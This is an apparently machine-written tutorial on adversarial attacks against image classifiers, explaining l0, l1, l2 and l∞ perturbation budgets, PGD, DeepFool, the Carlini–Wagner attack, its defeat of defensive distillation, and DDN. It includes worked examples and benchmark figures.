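# Adversarial attacks on image classifiers under l0, l1 and l2 norms, and the CleverHans and Foolbox libraries

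## Measuring the size of an image perturbation

An adversarial attack on an image classifier changes an image slightly so that the classifier assigns it the wrong label. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the term "adversarial example" for the altered image, and showed that barely visible changes could make a well-known network label a series of photographs "ostrich". Such attacks are now the usual way to test a classifier's robustness. The open-source libraries CleverHans and Foolbox implement them so that anyone can run them against their own model.

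Random noise reduces accuracy far less than an attack does. Szegedy and colleagues tested both on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable but left accuracy at 51%, while adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced it to 0%.

An attack needs a size limit, because otherwise the attacker could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog and count it as a success. A limit can also be too loose to be useful. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) that an attacker who may change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image into the same uniform grey, which fools any classifier. An earlier paper had reported 70% accuracy at a limit of 0.7, which could only mean that the attack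 used in the test was weak.

The perturbation, written δ, is the attacked image minus the original. The budget, ε, is the largest perturbation size the attacker may use. A threat model specifies which perturbations are allowed and what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker can compute the classifier's gradients, while a black-box attacker sees only its outputs.

### The l0, l1, l2 and l∞ norms

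To a program, an image is a list of d numbers, so δ is a list of d numbers too. A norm turns that list into a single size. For p of 1 or more, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, give the general formula as

‖δ‖ₚ = (|δ₁|ᵖ + |δ₂|ᵖ + … + |δ_d|ᵖ)^(1/p)

Take a toy image with four values and the perturbation δ = (0.6, 0, −0.3, 0.1).

- l0 counts the values that changed: 3.
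- l1 adds up the absolute changes: 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 1.0.
- l2 is the ordinary Euclidean length: √(0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01) = 0.678.
- l∞, the limit of the formula as p grows, is the largest single change: 0.6.

Strictly speaking, l0 is not a norm, because doubling a vector must double its norm, and doubling δ leaves its l0 count unchanged. A colour pixel has three values, so l0 can count either changed pixels or changed values. Carlini and Wagner count pixels, so a pixel counts once whether one or all three of its colour channels change. An l0 figure in pixels is not comparable with one in values.

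Which of two changes is larger can depend on the norm. The even change (0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3) is larger than the δ above in l0 (4) and l1 (1.2) but smaller in l2 (0.6) and l∞ (0.3). A model that is robust to one kind of change may therefore be vulnerable to another, and a robustness figure is nearly meaningless without its norm and budget.

Each image in CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 values. *Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) lists the usual perturbation budgets as 8/255 (about 0.031) in l∞, 0.5 in l2 and 12 in l1. None of these budgets is a stricter version of another. A perturbation at a corner of the l∞ ball changes all 3,072 values by the full 8/255. Its l2 length is 1.74, about three and a half times the l2 budget, and its l1 length is 96, about eight times the l1 budget. An l1 budget of 12 allows twelve values to change from 0 (black) to 1 (white),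 and each of those changes is about 32 times the l∞ budget.

The budgets are conventions, but there are reasons for them. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) bases its argument for l∞ on the precision of image files. An 8-bit image discards everything below 1/255 of the range, so a classifier should not respond differently when every value changes by less than that. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2021), a public leaderboard of robust models, uses established thresholds meant to preserve the true label, and halves the l∞ budget to 4/255 for the larger ImageNet photographs. Budgets are harder to compare across norms, because 0.5 in l2 is not inherently equivalent to 12 in l1. *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓ_p Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (Duhme, Eilers and Jiang, 2026) therefore chooses a budget for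 each norm, model and dataset that reduces accuracy to a third of its normal level.

Whatever the norm, every value in the attacked image must also stay between 0 and 1. This is called the box constraint. An attack that ignores it when choosing a perturbation will waste part of its budget on impossible changes, such as making a white pixel whiter.

### What the attack optimises

A classifier computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and outputs the class with the highest logit as its label. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. An optimiser can't use the label alone, because the label stays constant until it flips to another class. Attacks therefore use a loss, a smooth quantity that rises as the classifier gets closer to a mistake.

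The two basic choices, for an image with true class y, are

cross-entropy = −log(probability of class y)

logit difference = (highest logit among the other classes) − (logit of y)

The logit difference is positive exactly when the label is wrong. If the logits are 5, 3 and 1 and the first class is correct, softmax gives probabilities of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016, so the cross-entropy is 0.143 and the logit difference is −2. Multiplying all the logits by ten doesn't change the classifier's decisions, but the cross-entropy falls to about 0.000000002 and its gradient almost vanishes. The logit difference becomes −20 and keeps a usable gradient. The choice of loss can therefore determine whether an attack works. A later variant, the difference-of-logits-ratio loss, does not depend on the scale of the logits.

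An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a particular label t, usually by lowering the cross-entropy for t instead of raising it for the true label y. The difficulty depends on t, so Carlini and Wagner report separate figures for a random wrong class, the easiest wrong class and the hardest.

Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2025), in *AttackBench*, a benchmark of attack implementations, sort gradient-based attacks into two families. A fixed-budget attack searches for the greatest loss within the budget:

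maximise L(x + δ, y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ᵈ

A minimum-norm attack searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label:

minimise ‖δ‖ₚ over δ, subject to label(x + δ) ≠ y and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ᵈ

Szegedy and colleagues were the first to pose the minimum-norm problem, using the l2 norm and a target label. Because they could not solve it exactly for a neural network, they used L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser, to minimise a weighted sum of perturbation size and loss, and searched for a suitable weight.

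A single run of a minimum-norm attack gives the success rate at every perturbation budget. For example, if the attack finds perturbations of size 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.9 and 1.2 on five images, its success rate is 60% at a budget of 0.5 and 80% at a budget of 1. A fixed-budget attack run at 0.5 gives the success rate only for that budget, but it can use all its computation there and does not have to find the boundary between two labels precisely.

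### Projected gradient descent

The basic fixed-budget attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Mądry and colleagues made it the standard one. It runs as follows.

1. Start from the original image, or from a random point within the budget.
2. Run the model forward and backward once to get g, the gradient of the loss with respect to every value in the image.
3. Take a step of size α in the direction that raises the loss fastest.
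4. Project: if the step has left the permitted set, move to the nearest point inside it.
5. Repeat for a set number of steps, and keep the point with the highest loss.

The user may then restart from a new random point and keep the best result from all runs. Cinà and colleagues note that many existing implementations return the last point instead of the best one.

The projection depends on the norm. For the same δ = (0.6, 0, −0.3, 0.1), ignoring the box for now, an l∞ budget of 0.2 clips each value separately, which gives (0.2, 0, −0.2, 0.1). An l2 budget of 0.5 shrinks the whole vector by the same factor, to (0.44, 0, −0.22, 0.07). An l1 budget of 0.5 subtracts 0.2 from the size of every change, stopping at zero, which gives (0.4, 0, −0.1, 0) and removes the smallest change. l1 attacks produce sparse perturbations partly because of this projection and partly because of the step direction.

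Mądry and colleagues attacked MNIST with 40 steps of size 0.01 and an l∞ budget of 0.3. Because gradient steps could get stuck in poor local maxima, they restarted PGD 100,000 times on each of several images. The runs ended at different points but with very similar losses, so they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD. The experiment covers only l∞ and a few images from two small datasets, which is weak evidence for such a broad claim. The conjecture also depends on the step size and the loss being suited to the model.

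In 2026, PGD is used mostly in variants that set their own step size. Duhme and colleagues used one of these variants for l1. For other values of p, they used an adaptive Frank–Wolfe method, which also follows gradients but doesn't need a projection.

### The steepest step in each norm

Step 3 glossed over which direction raises the loss fastest. Close to the current image the loss is roughly linear, so a small perturbation δ changes it by about

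g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + g_dδ_d

The steepest step is the δ of size ε that maximizes this sum, so it depends on how we measure size.

An l∞ limit of ε allows each value in the image to change by up to ε, regardless of how much the others change. The loss therefore rises most when every value changes by the full ε, up where the gradient g is positive and down where it is negative. This perturbation is δ = ε·sign(g), and it raises the loss by ε times the l1 norm of g.

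Under l2, the sum equals the length of g times the length of δ times the cosine of the angle between them. With the length of δ fixed, the sum is largest when δ points in the same direction as g. So δ = ε·g/‖g‖₂, which is the gradient scaled to the budget ε, and the loss rises by ε‖g‖₂.

Under l1, the absolute changes to all the values can sum to at most ε. Changing value i by one unit can raise the loss by |gᵢ|, so the best step puts the whole change on the value with the largest |gᵢ|. This raises the loss by ε times the l∞ norm of g. An attack that repeats this step is very slow, because it changes one colour value of one pixel at a time, and the step also ignores the box constraint. Croce and Hein derive a corrected step that spreads the change over more coordinates.

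The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues takes a single sign step with the full l∞ budget. This attack is optimal for a linear model. They trained a logistic regression model to tell threes from sevens. Its error rate was 1.6%, and one sign step of size 0.25 raised it to 99%.

The l0 count does not fit this scheme because the perturbations within an l0 budget do not form a convex set. Projection works well on convex sets, which contain the whole straight line between any two of their points, and the l1, l2 and l∞ balls are all convex. With an l0 budget of one changed value, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both allowed, but their midpoint, (0.5, 0.5), is not, because it changes two values. An attack can still keep the k largest changes and set the rest to zero, but then a tiny step may swap one pixel for another, and the usual guarantees for step-and-project methods no longer hold.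 The count's gradient does not help either, because the count is constant except where it jumps.

### The dual-norm rule

Each rise in the loss equals the budget times a norm of the gradient. That norm is l1 for an l∞ budget, l2 for an l2 budget, and l∞ for an l1 budget. The two norms in each pair are dual to each other. *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (2021) defines the dual norm of a vector as its largest inner product with any vector of size at most 1, which is the steepest-step problem with ε = 1. For p-norms, the dual exponent q satisfies 1/p + 1/q = 1.

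The same rule gives the distance from an image to the decision boundary of a linear classifier. Suppose the classifier has weights (3, 4) and assigns one label when the score 3x₁ + 4x₂ + b is positive and the other when it is negative. If the current image has a score of 2, the attacker has to cancel a margin of 2. A perturbation of size 1 can lower the score by at most the dual norm of the weights, so the smallest perturbation that reaches the boundary has size equal to the margin divided by that dual norm.

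| Norm of δ | Dual norm of (3, 4) | Smallest perturbation | Its size |
|---|---|---|---|
| l1 | l∞: 4 | (0, −0.5) | 2/4 = 0.5 |
| l2 | l2: 5 | (−0.24, −0.32) | 2/5 = 0.4 |
| l∞ | l1: 7 | (−0.286, −0.286) | 2/7 = 0.286 |

Each of these perturbations lands exactly on the boundary, and going any further changes the label. No smaller perturbation can reach the boundary because, by Hölder's inequality, the inner product of w and δ never exceeds ‖w‖_q·‖δ‖ₚ. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) gives the general formula for every p ≥ 1 and credits it to a 1997 result by Melachrinoudis.

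The box can change these numbers. If the second value of the image is only 0.2, the l1 attacker cannot lower it by 0.5. Lowering it to zero cancels 0.8 of the margin. To cancel the other 1.2, the attacker has to change the first value by 0.4, because each unit of change there cancels only 3. The total change is then 0.6 instead of 0.5.

When an image has thousands of values instead of two, the rule explains much of why imperceptible attacks exist. Goodfellow and colleagues note that if n weights have an average size of m, a sign step of size ε shifts the score by εmn, which grows with the number of values while the l∞ size stays the same. On CIFAR-10, if every weight has size m, the usual l∞ budget shifts the score by 96m, the l2 budget by 28m and the l1 budget by 12m. If a few weights are much larger than the rest, the l1 shift grows relative to the other two.

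The rule also explains why random noise does little harm. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) proves that for a linear classifier with randomly chosen weights, random l2 noise must be longer than the worst-case perturbation by a factor on the order of √d to change the classification. For CIFAR-10, √d is about 55. In the paper's experiments, the prediction also held well for deep networks, whose decision boundaries are nearly flat close to an image. The paper also shows attacks on one such network for different values of p. Near p = 1 the perturbation is concentrated on a few pixels, and as p grows it spreads over all of them.

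Real networks are not linear, but applying the rule repeatedly still yields an attack. DeepFool (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) replaces the network with its linear approximation at the current image, finds the wrong class whose boundary is nearest, moves the image to that boundary, and repeats until the label changes. A final 2% overshoot carries the image across the boundary. On one CIFAR-10 network, DeepFool needed an average l2 perturbation of 3.0% of the image's l2 length, against 3.9% for the L-BFGS method and 13% for the fast gradient sign method. The comparison with the fast gradient sign method is a little unfair, because a sign step moves toward a corner of the l∞ ball, where l2 length is greatest.

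### Robust accuracy and gradient masking

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly under attack. In Cinà and colleagues' convention, attack success rate is one minus robust accuracy, because images the model already gets wrong count as successes at distance zero.

True robust accuracy accounts for every permitted perturbation, and nobody can compute it for a network of realistic size. Croce and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. Running an attack gives an upper bound, because every adversarial example it finds is real but it may miss others. Stronger attacks can tighten this bound. Mądry and colleagues trained an MNIST network on attacked images to make it robust (adversarial training). At a budget of 0.3, the same network's accuracy was 95.6% under a single sign step, 93.2% under 40 steps of PGD,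 and 89.3% under 100 steps with 20 restarts.

Some models make gradients useless without becoming robust, which is called gradient masking. The simplest example is a model that rounds its input to a few levels before classifying it. Rounding is flat almost everywhere, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to step in. The model looks invulnerable even though all its adversarial examples still exist.

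One warning sign is a black-box attack that beats the white-box ones, since an attacker with less information should not do better. Croce and colleagues detected a problem with one defence this way. Its robust accuracy was 18.5% under their standard suite of four attacks, and much of the reduction came from Square Attack, a black-box method. Robust accuracy dropped to 7.4% when they ran Square Attack with 30 restarts instead of one. Their leaderboard now excludes models that have zero gradients, randomise their output or run an optimisation loop on each input, because no standard attack measures their robustness reliably.

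### Norms and human perception

Norms are a poor proxy for how people perceive changes to an image. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) points out that a slight rotation or shift is barely noticeable to a person but produces a large norm distance, while removing a few important edges can change what people see with only a small norm distance. *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) notes that closeness in a norm may be neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike. In *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* (2019), Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues collected human ratings of attacked images, concluded that the norms do not correlate with human judgement, and tested fifteen other fidelity measures as possible substitutes.

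The main alternative is to measure distance with a neural network. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) limits the LPIPS distance between the original and attacked images. LPIPS compares the activations that two images produce inside a network, and it matches human similarity judgements well. But attackers can fool this network too. *E-LPIPS* (2019) presents image pairs that look different to people but have a small LPIPS distance, and pairs that look similar but have a large one. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) reports that imperceptible changes often reverse such metrics' similarity judgements.

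Norms are useful because claims about them can be checked. Anyone can compute an l2 distance and get the same answer, and a single counterexample disproves a claim that no perturbation within 8/255 changes a label. In their tutorial *Adversarial Robustness*, Mądry and Kolter call the choice of permitted perturbations an important question but set it aside, insisting that models have to cope with small norm-bounded ones regardless. That seems right, since a model that fails within a tiny perturbation budget has a real defect. But a model that passes may still fail when someone tilts the photograph, which is why Croce and colleagues describe robustness to small norm-bounded perturbations as necessary but not sufficient.

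## The Carlini–Wagner l2 attack and its faster successors

The first minimum-norm attacks used the l2 norm, and later attacks for l0 and l1 reuse much of their method. DeepFool, the simplest l2 attack described here, extends the exact solution for a linear classifier to a neural network.

### DeepFool

For a linear classifier with weights w, the shortest l2 perturbation that reaches the boundary is

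δ = −(score)·w / ‖w‖₂²

With the earlier example's weights of (3, 4) and score of 2, its length is 0.4.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues repeat this step on a network, using the gradient at the current image in place of w, until the label changes. Suppose the score after moving a distance r is 2 − 5r + 2r², so the boundary is at r = 0.5. The slope at the start is −5, so the first step goes to 0.4, where the score is still 0.32. The slope there is −3.4, so the second step adds 0.094, and the third brings the total to 0.49998. This is Newton's method for finding a root. In this example it approaches the boundary without crossing it, which is why DeepFool needs its final 2% overshoot.

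With more than two classes, DeepFool estimates the distance to each wrong class k as

(logit of the current class − logit of k) / ‖gradient of that difference‖₂

and steps toward the nearest. The class with the second-highest logit isn't always the nearest one. If it trails by 2 and the gradient has length 5, its boundary is 0.4 away, while a class that trails by 3 with a gradient of length 10 is only 0.3 away. To use DeepFool with another norm, one replaces the gradient's l2 length with its dual norm and takes the matching steepest step.

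DeepFool usually needed fewer than three steps. On one CIFAR-10 network it took 1.1 seconds per image, while the older L-BFGS method took more than 50 seconds to find perturbations of about the same size. This speed made DeepFool practical for ImageNet, where perturbations with 0.19% of the image's l2 norm fooled the GoogLeNet network.

DeepFool is greedy, though, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues do not guarantee that it finds the shortest perturbation. It stops as soon as the label changes, without searching along the boundary for a closer point. They also showed that inaccurate estimates of the shortest perturbation can give a misleading picture of robustness. When they retrained a CIFAR-10 network on images from the fast gradient sign method, measuring robustness with that same method exaggerated the effect of the retraining and missed an initial loss of robustness that DeepFool detected.

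DeepFool had the same problem on a larger scale. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018) attacked an undefended CIFAR-10 network with several methods in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*. At an l2 budget of 0.5, the network still classified 38.3% of images correctly under DeepFool but only 0.2% under the Carlini–Wagner attack, so testing with DeepFool alone would have made it look much more robust than it was.

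### The Carlini–Wagner objective

Carlini and Wagner set out to find the shortest perturbation that gives an image a chosen target label t. Because the label itself gives no gradient, they followed Szegedy and colleagues in replacing the requirement with a penalty:

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c·f(x + δ) over δ, subject to x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ᵈ

f(x′) = max( (highest logit among the classes other than t) − (logit of t), −κ )

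The first term keeps the perturbation short, the second pushes the image toward class t, and the weight c sets the balance between them.

If the logits are 5, 3 and 1 and the second class is the target, the highest other logit exceeds the target's by 2, so f = 2, and following the gradient to reduce f narrows that gap. Once the target's logit is the highest, the difference is negative. With κ = 0, the outer maximum then keeps f at 0, where it has no gradient, so only the distance term affects the image, pulling it back toward the original. The image therefore stays near the decision boundary, and the attack keeps the smallest perturbation that produced the target label. Without the outer maximum, the optimiser could keep increasing the target's lead at the expense of distance.

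The constant κ is called the confidence margin. With κ = 5, f keeps falling until the target's logit exceeds every other logit by 5. Carlini and Wagner use κ = 0 to find the shortest perturbations and larger values to find adversarial examples that also fool other models. To test the effect of larger values, they trained two MNIST networks, each on half of the training data, and attacked one of them. The share of adversarial examples that also fooled the other network rose steadily with κ and came close to 100% at κ = 20.

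An untargeted version uses the true label's logit minus the highest other logit. Carlini and Wagner didn't study it separately. They note that attacking every wrong class in turn and keeping the closest result is slower but often more accurate.

Carlini and Wagner chose f by testing seven candidates on MNIST. With randomly chosen targets, the logit difference and cross-entropy both succeeded every time, but cross-entropy's average distortion was about 25% larger. When the difference was computed from softmax probabilities instead of logits, it succeeded only 44% of the time.

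Their explanation is that no single value of c suits a loss whose slope changes greatly between the original image and the adversarial example. Near the original image, the target's probability is almost zero, and so is its gradient. They measured an average gradient of about 2⁻²⁰ there and 2⁻¹ at the nearest adversarial example, a roughly 500,000-fold increase. A c large enough to start changing the image is far too large near the boundary, where it makes the loss outweigh the distance term. For one of the probability-based losses, the average c that worked was about a million. Logits, by contrast, change almost linearly along the straight line between the two images, so the balance between the two terms stays roughly constant.

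### Keeping pixel values between 0 and 1

The box constraint remains. Carlini and Wagner remove it by changing variables. Instead of changing the pixel values directly, the attack changes an unrestricted number w for each value and computes

x + δ = ½(tanh(w) + 1)

The tanh function always lies between −1 and 1, so the resulting pixel value stays in the valid range of 0 to 1 however far the optimiser moves w. A pixel value of 0.9 corresponds to w = 1.10. Increasing w to 2 gives 0.982, and increasing it to 5 gives 0.99995.

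An exactly white or black pixel would need an infinite w, so implementations first shrink the range of pixel values slightly. The code file *l2 attack*, for example, shifts pixel values to run from −0.5 to 0.5 and multiplies them by 1.999999 instead of 2 before applying the inverse of tanh.

PGD takes the simpler approach of clipping the values after every step. Carlini and Wagner were wary of combining this with optimisers that have momentum, because clipping moves the image but leaves the accumulated momentum unchanged. They also tried putting the clip inside f, which creates flat regions. If a value has gone far beyond 1, a small change to it has no effect on f, so the gradient can't bring it back.

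Carlini and Wagner's measurements suggest that the change of variables matters less than the choice of loss. With the logit-difference loss and random targets, clipping after each step gave distortions about 2% smaller than the tanh change of variables did, and clipping inside the loss function gave distortions about 18% larger.

Carlini and Wagner optimise with Adam, a form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each value using running averages of past gradients. Plain gradient descent and gradient descent with momentum found equally good solutions but took much longer. Because any such method can get stuck in a poor local minimum, the attack can restart from random points no farther from the original image than the best adversarial example found so far.

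The last step is to round the result, because image files store only 256 levels per value. The perturbations are small enough that rounding can undo some of them. If the attack fails after rounding, Carlini and Wagner change one pixel value at a time until it works again, which always succeeded in their tests.

### Searching for the weight c

The linear classifier from before shows how c behaves. Its score is 2 and its weights have length 5, so moving a distance r in the best direction lowers the score to 2 − 5r. Before the image reaches the boundary, the objective is

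r² + c(2 − 5r)

which is smallest at r = 2.5c. With c = 0.1, the attack stops at r = 0.25, where the score is still 0.75 and the label has not changed. Moving any farther would add more to the distance term than it would take off the penalty. The boundary lies at r = 0.4, so the attack needs c to be at least 0.16.

For a network, this threshold is unknown in advance and differs from image to image, so the attack searches for it. A common version starts at c = 0.01, multiplies c by ten until the attack succeeds, then repeatedly tries the midpoint between the largest c that failed and the smallest that worked. Nine rounds on the linear example go as follows.

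| Round | c | Score at the end | Result | Range for the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 1.875 | fails | above 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.75 | fails | above 0.1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | succeeds | 0.1 to 1 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 0 | succeeds | 0.1 to 0.55 |
| 5 | 0.325 | 0 | succeeds | 0.1 to 0.325 |
| 6 | 0.2125 | 0 | succeeds | 0.1 to 0.2125 |
| 7 | 0.1563 | 0.047 | fails | 0.1563 to 0.2125 |
| 8 | 0.1844 | 0 | succeeds | 0.1563 to 0.1844 |
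| 9 | 0.1703 | 0 | succeeds | 0.1563 to 0.1703 |

Each row is a complete run of the optimiser. In this example, every successful run ends at the same distance of 0.4, so the rounds after the third do not improve the result. A network's boundary is curved, so with a large c the image may end up at a more distant part of it, because the first steps follow whichever direction lowers f fastest, regardless of distance.

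Carlini and Wagner found that on MNIST the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1 and always succeeded with c above 1, though the larger values produced longer perturbations. The smallest c that worked gave a result within 5% of the best one for 70% of images, and within 30% for 98%.

### The attack on defensive distillation

The attack became known because it broke defensive distillation, which had looked very strong. Distillation originally meant training a small network to reproduce the output probabilities of a large one. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) turned it into a defence that uses two networks of the same size.

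1. Train a first network, dividing its logits by a constant T, the temperature, before the softmax.
2. Record the probabilities it gives for every training image.
3. Train a second network on those probabilities instead of the original labels, again dividing by T.
4. Use the second network without dividing its logits.

Papernot and colleagues reported that defensive distillation lowered an attack's success rate on one network from 95% to less than 0.5%. They attributed the drop to distillation shrinking the gradients by a factor of 10³⁰.

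Carlini and Wagner found that the gradients had shrunk for a reason that had little to do with robustness. A network trained with its logits divided by 100 learns to produce logits about 100 times larger. In their measurements, the absolute values of the logits summed to an average of 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for a distilled one. If logits of 5, 3 and 1 become 500, 300 and 100, the softmax probability of the second class is about 10⁻⁸⁷. The 32-bit numbers generally used for neural networks can't represent anything that small, so the computer stores zero, and the gradient of the cross-entropy becomes zero too. An attack that follows this gradient can't find a direction in which to change the image, and the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) therefore notes that defensive distillation can be regarded as gradient masking.

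Carlini and Wagner (2016) broke the defence by undoing the scaling. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, they took an existing attack, reduced the inputs to the softmax and made two other small changes. The modified attack made the classifier assign a chosen wrong label to 96.4% of MNIST images, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average.

Carlini and Wagner's full l2 attack doesn't need this correction because f uses the logits directly. They retrained the defence on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with T = 100, the value that Papernot and colleagues had found most effective, and tested it against the l2 attack and its l0 and l∞ variants. All three succeeded on 100% of images from both datasets, even when the target was the hardest wrong class.

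The distances are better evidence than that figure, because any attack that produced the target label counted as a success, however large its perturbation.

| Mean l2 distance, random target | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 1.76 | 0.33 |
| Distilled network | 2.2 | 0.60 |

Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation added almost no value. It nearly doubled the l2 distance on CIFAR-10, but the distance was still close to the usual budget of 0.5, even for a targeted attack, which is harder than an untargeted one.

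In the original work, raising the distillation temperature T from 1 to 5 to 100 cut the attack's success rate on MNIST from 91% to 24% to 0.5%. When Carlini and Wagner varied T over the same range, the average length of their l2 perturbations had almost no correlation with T (−0.05). A higher temperature made the old attacks fail more often but did not move the decision boundary farther from the images.

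The attack succeeds mostly because of its loss. Carlini and Wagner report that even the old L-BFGS attack worked on distilled networks once they used the logit difference as its loss. They do not explain why the fast gradient sign method still failed after they divided the logits by the distillation temperature T.

Carlini and Wagner also broke the defence without using its gradients. They attacked an ordinary network using a high confidence margin, κ, and passed the resulting images to the distilled one. With κ = 40 the transfer succeeded every time, although an undefended second network had needed only κ = 20. This transfer test is useful for any defence that masks gradients, and they recommend that designers run it alongside a strong direct attack.

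### The cost of the search

The attack's main weakness is that it is slow. In their comparison of losses, Carlini and Wagner ran 20 rounds of the search over c with 10,000 Adam steps in each, or 200,000 steps per image. They found that 1,000 steps usually brought a round close to its final result. Implementations often use fewer steps. The *carlini wagner* module in Perceptron Robustness Benchmark, for instance, defaults to five rounds of up to 1,000 steps, starting from c = 0.01.

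Rony and colleagues ran the Carlini–Wagner attack for nine rounds of up to 10,000 steps each, and a round could end early if it stopped improving. The attack still needed about 54,000 gradient computations per image on MNIST and 21,000 on ImageNet. Attacking 1,000 ImageNet images took over 35 hours on a single consumer graphics card.

The attack takes about two minutes per image, which is tolerable for a one-off test but too slow for adversarial training, which has to attack every training image repeatedly. Cutting the number of steps doesn't solve the problem, because too few remain for the search over c. Rony and colleagues limited the attack to 100 steps in total and tuned its settings for each dataset. On MNIST, with the hardest wrong class as the target, it succeeded on 70% of images when it divided the steps among four values of c, and on 32% when it used them all on one.

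No single value of c works for all images, either. On MNIST, Rony and colleagues found that the best value ranged from 2⁻¹¹ (about 0.0005) to 2⁵ (32), and that adversarially trained networks often needed larger values than ordinary ones.

### DDN: separating direction from length

Rony and colleagues' attack, Decoupled Direction and Norm (DDN), has no constant c. It splits the perturbation into a direction and a length. It improves the direction by following the gradient, and it shortens the length by 5% if the current image already fools the classifier or increases it by 5% if not.

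Starting with δ = 0 and a length of ε = 1, each step does the following.

1. Compute the gradient g of the cross-entropy at the current image. For a targeted attack, use the target label and reverse the sign.
2. Add a step of fixed size in that direction: δ ← δ + α·g/‖g‖₂.
3. Set the new length: ε ← (1 − γ)ε if the current image is adversarial, and ε ← (1 + γ)ε if it is not, with γ = 0.05.
4. Rescale the perturbation to that length, so that the new image is x + ε·δ/‖δ‖₂.
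5. Clip the values to the range from 0 to 1, and round them to the 256 levels of an image file.

The step size α falls from 1 to 0.01 along a cosine curve over the run, so the direction changes a lot at first and settles later. The attack then returns the adversarial image closest to the original.

Here ε changes at every step, instead of being a budget set by the user, and settles around the distance to the boundary. On the linear classifier, where that distance is 0.4, every gradient points the same way, so the direction is right from the start and only the length needs adjusting. Ignoring clipping and rounding, the length goes from 1 to 1.05, because the original image isn't adversarial, and then shrinks by 5% at a time to 0.417 at step 19. Step 20 takes it to 0.396, which is too short, so step 21 lengthens it to 0.416.

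The length then alternates between the two sides of the boundary, but each pair of steps shortens it by a quarter of a percent, because growing by 5% and shrinking by 5% multiplies it by 1.05 × 0.95 = 0.9975. By step 51 the attack has an adversarial example at length 0.4007, without needing a series of runs with different values of c.

The value of γ is based on the smallest possible change to an 8-bit image, which alters one value by 1/255. Because of rounding, the attack must be able to reach any perturbation length below 1.5/255 to find that change. Shrinking the length from 1 to 1.5/255 in 100 steps requires a γ of about 0.05.

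Carlini and Wagner rejected cross-entropy because its gradient varies so much in size. DDN can use it because step 2 keeps only the gradient's direction. Dividing the gradient by its length works when the gradient is tiny, but not when it is exactly zero, as it is on many images with a distilled network. In those cases DDN would also need a loss that uses the logits.

### What DDN saves

Rony and colleagues compared the attacks on 1,000 images from each dataset, without a target label. The DDN figures below are for 100 steps.

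| Dataset | Attack | Mean l2 distance | Gradients per image | Time for 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Carlini–Wagner | 1.396 | 54,007 | 14 minutes |
| MNIST | DDN | 1.456 | 100 | 1.5 seconds |
| CIFAR-10 | Carlini–Wagner | 0.154 | 36,009 | 30 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 | DDN | 0.150 | 100 | 4.7 seconds |
| ImageNet | Carlini–Wagner | 0.469 | 21,309 | 35.5 hours |
| ImageNet | DDN | 0.383 | 100 | 10 minutes |

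Both attacks succeeded on every image, except on ImageNet, where DDN missed 0.4% of images and needed 300 steps to reach 100% success. With 1,000 steps, DDN's average distance on MNIST fell to 1.424, still slightly larger than the Carlini–Wagner result.

The savings in time are too large to doubt, but the improvement in distance on ImageNet is less certain. Rony and colleagues' own port of the Carlini–Wagner attack needed an average distance of 0.469 against Inception v3, while DDN needed 0.362 with 1,000 steps. But Carlini and Wagner had reported 0.32 for their attack against a network of the same design. DeepFool's average was 0.91 in Carlini and Wagner's test and 0.38 in Rony and colleagues'. The two teams used different images and implementations, so their numbers are not directly comparable, but gaps this large make it hard to say which attack finds the shorter perturbations on ImageNet.

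DDN and the Carlini–Wagner attack were almost equally effective against a network that Mądry and colleagues had made robust by adversarial training. At an l2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy was 56.9% under DDN with 1,000 steps, 57.1% under Carlini–Wagner and 64.7% under DeepFool. Taking the shortest perturbation that any of the three attacks found for each image lowered robust accuracy to 56.1%, so even the two stronger attacks each missed a few adversarial examples that another found.

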